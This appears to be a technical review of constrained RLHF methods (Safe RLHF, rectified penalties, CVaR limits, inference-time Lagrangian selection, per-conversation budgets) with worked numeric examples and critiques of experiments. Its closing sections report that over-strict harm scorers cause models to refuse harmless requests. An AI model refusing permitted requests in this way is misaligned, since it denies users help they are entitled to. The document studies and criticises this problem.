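Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a randomly generated problem with ten states and four actions, using γ = 0.9, b = 0.55 and H = 80. They drew the helpfulness and harmlessness scores at random between 0 and 1 and then rescaled them. The experiment used simulated evaluators and no language model. The evaluators' comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and their verdicts of "harmless" came from a logistic curve centred on b. The researchers ran each algorithm with 16, 64 and 256 evaluators per question.

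With NPGPD-HF, the gap between the policy's reward value and the optimum fell quickly and then levelled off. Most of the benefit of adding evaluators came from going from 16 to 64, and 256 did almost no better. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the bias from inverting votes had nearly disappeared by 64 evaluators. The constraint violation fell at about the same rate for all three evaluator counts. ZPGPD-HF improved much more slowly and depended more on the number of evaluators. Its final reward value was markedly worse with only 16, and its final constraint violation was similar with 64 and 256.

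The ranking of the two algorithms agrees with the theorems, but two omissions make the results harder to interpret. One is that Liu and colleagues don't explain how they rescaled the scores. If the scores still ran from 0 to 1, totals could reach 10, and a floor of 0.55 would require an average harmlessness of only 0.055. Choosing the most harmful of four random actions in every state would still give an average of about 0.2, so the constraint would almost never matter. The simulation started with a violation, so the rescaling must have made the constraint harder to meet.

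The simulation may multiply the scores by 1−γ, so that totals run from 0 to 1. The floor would then require an average of 0.55, slightly above the 0.5 that random behaviour would achieve. But this would also shrink the differences between trajectories to about 0.1, so the simulated evaluators would agree with the true ranking only about 52% of the time. How much information 16 evaluators provide therefore also depends on the rescaling.

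It is also unclear whether the optimum accounts for the constraint. Liu and colleagues say they computed it by value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that normally solves an MDP without constraints. If they ignored the constraint, the benchmark was too high and even a perfect constrained policy would show a gap, which might explain part of the levelling-off. They could have used value iteration correctly by applying it to the blended reward with the best multiplier, since strong duality makes the two optimal values equal, but they don't mention doing so. The linear programme in their appendix would have given the constrained optimum directly.

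The simulation is also an easy test of long-term planning. The researchers generated transitions so that any state can plausibly follow any other, with probabilities mostly between 0.06 and 0.14. An action therefore has little influence on what happens next, unlike a reply that steers a conversation towards a dangerous topic. Because the simulated evaluators knew b and used the assumed link functions, the results also can't show what happens when people apply their own standard of harmlessness.

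### The average policy and the final policy

Both theorems concern the average over all T iterations, so the bound on the violation can be zero even if many of the policies break the constraint. In the two-state example, when the multiplier cycled, the average met the floor exactly, but a developer who stopped training at a random point would have had a 4/7 chance of releasing the policy that always answers the risky request.

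Liu and colleagues prove that some single policy matches the average performance. Finding it requires averaging the policies' discounted visit counts rather than their action probabilities. In the two-state example, averaging the visit counts gives the correct policy, which holds back half the time. Averaging the probabilities of holding back gives 3/7, so the resulting policy answers too often and falls below the floor. For a language model, nobody can compute visit counts for every possible transcript.

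A *last-iterate* guarantee, by contrast, covers the policy at the end of training. Ding and colleagues (2023) point out that a guarantee about averages can hold even while individual policies swing back and forth across the constraint. They give two methods for discounted constrained MDPs whose policies converge to an optimal one. One adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on large multipliers, which dampens the swings. The other, called *optimistic*, adjusts each update using a prediction of the next one. If the designer also makes the constraint slightly stricter than necessary, the final policy can avoid any violation of the original constraint. Both methods work from scores for reward and utility, without human comparisons.

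Li and colleagues, whose two-response example showed the effect of a KL penalty, applied the optimistic approach to RLHF in 2026. They first use a simple game to explain why ordinary primal-dual training can fail. One player picks x to increase xy, and the other picks y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take a step of 0.1 times their own gradient, the point (x, y) spirals outwards, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times as far from the solution as at the start.

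An optimistic update replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which extrapolates the latest change by one step. If the shortfall in harmlessness has just dropped from 0.3 to 0.2, the multiplier's update uses 0.1, so the multiplier's growth slows before it overshoots. In the same game, the optimistic players are at about 0.61 of their original distance after 100 steps, and they keep getting closer.

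For single responses with a KL penalty, Li and colleagues prove that the final policy and multiplier approach the constrained optimum at a geometric rate, meaning that a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. The proof requires a policy that can represent any set of response probabilities. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a region around the optimum, and the size of that region depends on the errors in each update.

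They also trained Alpaca-7B on the Safe RLHF project's data, scoring responses with the project's published reward and cost models. They applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. The optimistic version met the safety constraint while keeping competitive rewards, whereas the ordinary version became less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored higher on both reward and safety. Because the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that would make ordinary training unstable, the experiment shows that optimism can stabilise an unstable run, but not that it improves on a well-tuned one. They also evaluated the results with the same reward and cost models used in training.

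Neither last-iterate result covers Liu and colleagues' setting. Ding and colleagues handle discounted totals but not human votes, while Li and colleagues start from human preferences but use fitted models and single responses. A developer using NPGPD-HF or ZPGPD-HF would therefore need to measure the final policy's harmlessness separately before releasing it.

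## Two prompts and one average: constraints stricter than an expected total

Measuring the final policy's average harmlessness before release can miss a prompt that the model always answers unsafely. Suppose a model receives only two prompts, equally often. Its response to the first has a cost of −3 and its response to the second has a cost of +1, where a positive cost means unsafe. The average is −1, so the model meets a Safe RLHF constraint that the average cost must be at most 0, even though everyone who sends the second prompt gets an unsafe response.

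This is the "safety compensation" that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes. An adjustable multiplier doesn't correct it, because while the average stays below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero and training improves only helpfulness. The cost of the second response could rise to 3 before the multiplier started to grow again.

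Peng and colleagues saw this in practice. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer, but penalising each unsafe response did.

### Counting only the violations

Their method replaces each cost C with the *rectified* cost max(C, 0). In the two-prompt example, −3 becomes 0 and +1 stays the same, so the rectified average is 0.5. Rectified costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if every response is safe. Apart from the usual KL penalty, training aims to

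maximise E[R] − λ E[max(C, 0)],

where R is the helpfulness score. After each step, λ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a cap, and it never falls. Responses with a cost of zero or less train the model only to be more helpful, and unsafe responses train it on both scores.

Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the weight λ may have to grow without bound to make every response safe. No policy can have a rectified average below zero, so none can satisfy the constraint strictly. Slater's condition therefore fails, and its upper bound on the multiplier no longer applies. If the unsafe response to the second prompt is 2 points more helpful than a refusal, for example, λ must exceed 2 before the refusal scores higher. The KL penalty also leaves some probability on every response that the reference model might give, so training with a capped λ can make unsafe responses rare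 but can't rule them out.

Peng and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF on two small models.

| Starting model | Training | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified penalty | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
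| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B shows safety compensation in a real model. Its average cost was −12.50, far below the limit of 0, but nearly one response in ten was still unsafe. The comparison on Llama-3.2-3B is the fairer test of the rectified penalty, because for Alpaca-7B the researchers used the Safe RLHF model its developers had already published. The cost-model column uses the same scorer as in training. GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts, so its lower percentages don't measure the scorer's error directly, but it ranked the methods in the same order.

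### Rectifying after averaging

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also uses a rectified penalty, but takes the average first:

maximise E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0),

where d is the limit on the average cost and λ is fixed. In the two-prompt example with d = 0, the average is −1 and the penalty is zero. The method therefore permits safety compensation, and the paper acknowledges that it enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

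If helpfulness scores run from 0 to R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. A larger violation would incur a penalty above R_max, which no gain in helpfulness could offset. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, λ = 100 is enough. This bound applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach.

In the two-state example, a fixed rectified penalty can single out the correct policy, which answers the risky request half the time. No fixed weight on harmlessness in the blended reward could do this. With a rectified penalty and a weight of 3, always answering scores 0.667, answering half the time scores 0.889 and never answering scores 0.296. The correct policy scores highest because harmlessness above the floor adds no bonus.

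Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier that scores responses from 0 to 1, which limits how much a safe response can offset. With d = 0.1, it takes nine responses with a cost of 0 to offset one with a cost of 1. On an open-ended scale, a single very safe response could offset several unsafe ones.

Human evaluators compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. It won 59.5% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 new *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests, it gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to the new classifier. Because the penalty and the cost model changed together, these results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

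### Confidence that an average holds

A finite sample of responses can make a model look safer than it is. To address this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test the trained model on prompts that they set aside beforehand. They calculate an upper bound on its average cost,

sample average + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

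where m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability that it returns a model whose true average is above the limit is then at most δ, which the developer chooses.

The two-prompt model passes this test easily. Suppose 100 test responses split evenly between costs of −3 and +1. The standard deviation is about 2, and for δ = 0.1 the upper bound on the average cost is −0.74. With 4,000 responses it is −0.96. More data increases certainty that the average is below zero, but half of the responses are still unsafe.

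The constraint used in training is stricter than the final test, to make the model more likely to pass that test. It uses a pessimistic cost, which is the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With batches of 64, 4,000 test prompts and the paper's settings, the multiple is about 0.69. The two-prompt model then has a pessimistic cost of −1 + 0.69 × 2 = 0.38 and breaks the constraint. Penalising the spread of costs makes safety compensation harder but doesn't prevent it. If the model's response to the first prompt had a cost of −6, the pessimistic cost would be −0.09 and the model would satisfy the constraint.

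In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be only 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits, from 0 down to −12, on a larger model. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They ran this comparison only once.

The guarantee assumes that people send the same mix of prompts after release as during testing. Chittepu and colleagues note that attackers may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

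### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, called RAD, which compares the full distribution of a model's costs with that of the reference model it started from. RAD aims for *first-order stochastic dominance*, which here means that for every level of cost, the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed it.

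The method sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them at each quantile q, such as the median or the 90th percentile. The constraint is

∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q gives the cost at each quantile, w sets how much each quantile counts, and κ is the required improvement.

Suppose the reference model's responses to the two prompts have costs of −1 and +1, and the new model's have costs of −3 and +1. The lower half of the cost distribution has improved by 2, and the upper half hasn't changed. If w weights both halves equally, the average improvement is 1, and the new model passes for κ = 1 despite its unsafe response. If w counts only the worst half, the improvement is zero and the model fails for any positive κ. An average over only the worst cases is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR.

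The formula also leaves out quantiles where the new model is worse. With costs of −5 and +3, the equally weighted improvement is 2 even though the worst responses have become more harmful, so the constraint alone doesn't guarantee dominance. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted average cost falls by at least κ minus any such deterioration, and report that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges.

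They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven choices of w and compared each result with Safe RLHF. The table shows four of the seven choices. The last two columns give results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Weighting | Safe responses on ordinary test set | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
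| One quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst cases (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponential, rising with cost | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses to 93% of the ordinary test set, so limiting the whole distribution helped only when the worst responses were given more weight. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but much lower costs among its worst responses, as intended. It was also less helpful. Its small lead on HarmBench is within the variation between training runs.

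### Weighing harm when the model generates text

A developer can also apply a multiplier after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA; Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and estimates the multiplier λ from a small set of prompts. For each prompt, the developer samples several responses and scores them for helpfulness r and cost c. Increasing λ never raises the expected cost of the ideal reweighted policy, so a simple search finds the λ at which that cost meets the limit. For each new prompt, the system then generates N responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

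The same λ applies to every prompt, so the system can choose an unsafe response even when a safe one is available. For Llama-3.2-3B, the estimated λ was 0.6. If an unsafe reply has r = 3 and c = 1 and a refusal has r = 0 and c = −3, their scores are 2.4 and 1.8, so the system returns the unsafe reply. Like Safe RLHF, LARA aims to keep the average cost within a limit, but this interpretation applies only when the system chooses between complete responses. When LARA guides each token, the paper describes it as a heuristic.

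In tests with the published reward and cost models, choosing between complete responses gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which changes the model, did better still. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, changing λ made little difference. According to the paper, this is because the judge tends to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The estimate of λ may also be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from the ones people send. The paper suggests re-estimating λ on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values, but doesn't prove that this works.

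A simpler rule for the two-prompt problem would discard every response with a positive cost and return the most helpful of the rest. This would enforce the limit on each response, as far as the scorer can detect harm, but the system would need a fallback when no response passes.

### Limits on every step and every conversation

A limit on a conversation can be made stricter by applying it to each step instead of the total, or to every conversation instead of the average. Wachi and colleagues give formulas for all the combinations. A condition that holds with probability 1 is said to hold *almost surely*.

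The table applies four limits to two policies, with γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 for a harmful turn and 0 for a harmless one.

| Limit | 1% risk of harm on every turn | One certain harmful turn, at t = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted total at most 0.1 | Pass | Pass |
| Expected cost of each step at most 0.01 | Pass | Fail |
| Discounted total at most 0.1 in every conversation | Fail | Pass |
| Cost at most 0.01 on every step of every conversation | Fail | Fail |

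Limiting the expected harm at each step prevents a policy from shifting harm to late turns, but because the limit averages over prompts, one person's safe conversation can still offset another's harmful one. Limiting the discounted total in every conversation prevents this offsetting, but late harm still counts for less.

To keep every conversation within a total, a policy needs to know how much of the allowance remains. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) adds this number to the state, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one and removes the need for a Lagrange multiplier. Its definition of the remaining allowance z leads to the update

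new z = (z − cost of the latest step)/γ.

Dividing the remaining allowance by γ expresses it in terms of the next step's cost, which has less weight in the discounted total. With γ = 0.9, the allowance z grows by a ninth on every harmless turn. If it starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.111 after one harmless turn and 1.015 after 22, enough for one wholly harmful turn, which is why the policy in the table passes. A developer who wants late harm to count fully should set γ to 1.

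Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, also add the remaining budget to the state. They study policies that must satisfy the constraint in the worst case when transition probabilities differ from those in training. Their budget is the utility the policy still has to earn. Suppose a conversation has three replies whose harmlessness scores must add up to at least 2.5, without discounting. After a first reply that scores 1, the other two must add up to at least 1.5. A second reply that scores 0.4 would make the target unreachable, because the last reply can't score 1.1. Working backwards from the end of the conversation gives the permitted replies at each step. A reply is permitted only if the policy can still reach the target whatever the user does next.

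### Why gambling stops helping

Under an average constraint, the best policy sometimes chooses randomly between a safe and an unsafe action. Suppose the last reply in the example must average at least 0.7 for harmlessness. A cautious reply scores 1.0, and a more helpful one scores 0.4. Choosing each half the time meets the target exactly. But each conversation that gets the more helpful reply ends 0.3 short, and a safer reply in another conversation can't make up the shortfall in that one.

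A rule that applies to every conversation therefore excludes any action that might make the target impossible to meet, even if the policy would rarely take it. Randomising between the remaining actions doesn't help, because the expected helpfulness of a mixture can't exceed that of its best action. Ganguly and Ghosh conclude that some optimal policy under this rule makes no random choices, so the objection that an assistant shouldn't decide at random whether to answer a risky request no longer applies.

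The stricter rule can lower the maximum achievable reward. In one of their examples, the maximum is 1/2 under the average constraint but 0 under the stricter rule. Partly for this reason, their main algorithm enforces only the average version at each step, and may still randomise. It guarantees a limit on the worst-case *expected* shortfall in utility. They point out that a variant could meet the target in every conversation if the developer knew every state that might follow each action.

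In tests on two small simulated problems, only the main algorithm stayed within the safety limit throughout training. On one problem, it earned less reward than most of the other methods. Ganguly and Ghosh deliberately chose thresholds that the other methods might be unable to meet, so the tests show that tracking the budget can help, but not how often it would.

### The price of a stricter limit

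Some strict limits are impossible to meet. A policy can satisfy a limit on every conversation only if it has a safe option in every state it might reach, including states that users create with unusual or hostile messages. Ganguly and Ghosh have to assume that such a policy exists, and note that the assumption fails in some problems if the worst case can include a jump to any state. Training alone can't rule out every unsafe response. A filter can block the ones a scorer identifies, but the response it substitutes must also be safe, and some refusals are harmful.

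Strict limits can also prevent useful help when intentions are hidden. In the earlier locked-door example, 1.2% of the people who answered the model's question convincingly were burglars. An average limit of 2% would allow the model to give instructions to everyone who answered convincingly. If harm depends on who receives the instructions, a limit on every conversation would require the model to refuse all the homeowners too, because it can't distinguish them from those burglars.

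Stricter constraints have had mixed effects on helpfulness in experiments. The rectified penalty made both of Peng and colleagues' models slightly more helpful than before training, while RAD's CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF. Average scores like these can hide unnecessary refusals, so a developer should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The harm scorer causes many of those refusals. If it wrongly marks a safe response as unsafe, the mistake has only a small effect on the total under an average constraint, but it can block a useful answer under a limit on every response. Pandit and colleagues had people check the scores for 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, and people agreed with it on 86 of them. The new classifier accepted 786, and people judged 714 of those safe. A filter using the older cost model would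 therefore have blocked at least 628 safe responses. One of the paper's examples is a reply that advised calling a locksmith, which the older model scored as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors partly to sensitive words and partly to the training data. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero when the other responses are even safer. Their own classifier learns only from safety labels, but it counts any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intention, which may cause a different kind of refusal.

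The high-confidence method, RAD and LARA all used cost models trained only on comparisons. The Safe RLHF experiments showed that such a model can't reliably tell safe responses from unsafe ones. A developer could therefore be 90% confident that the average cost is below zero without knowing whether a response with a cost of zero is safe. RAD's constraint avoids part of this problem because adding the same number to every cost leaves the improvement over the reference model unchanged, but a response can improve on those of an unsafe reference model and still be unsafe.

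Missed harm is more dangerous than false alarms under a strict filter. Suppose a system generates ten responses to a dangerous request, and the scorer rejects nine but passes a detailed harmful answer. The filter then returns the harmful answer, even if one of the rejected responses was a harmless refusal.
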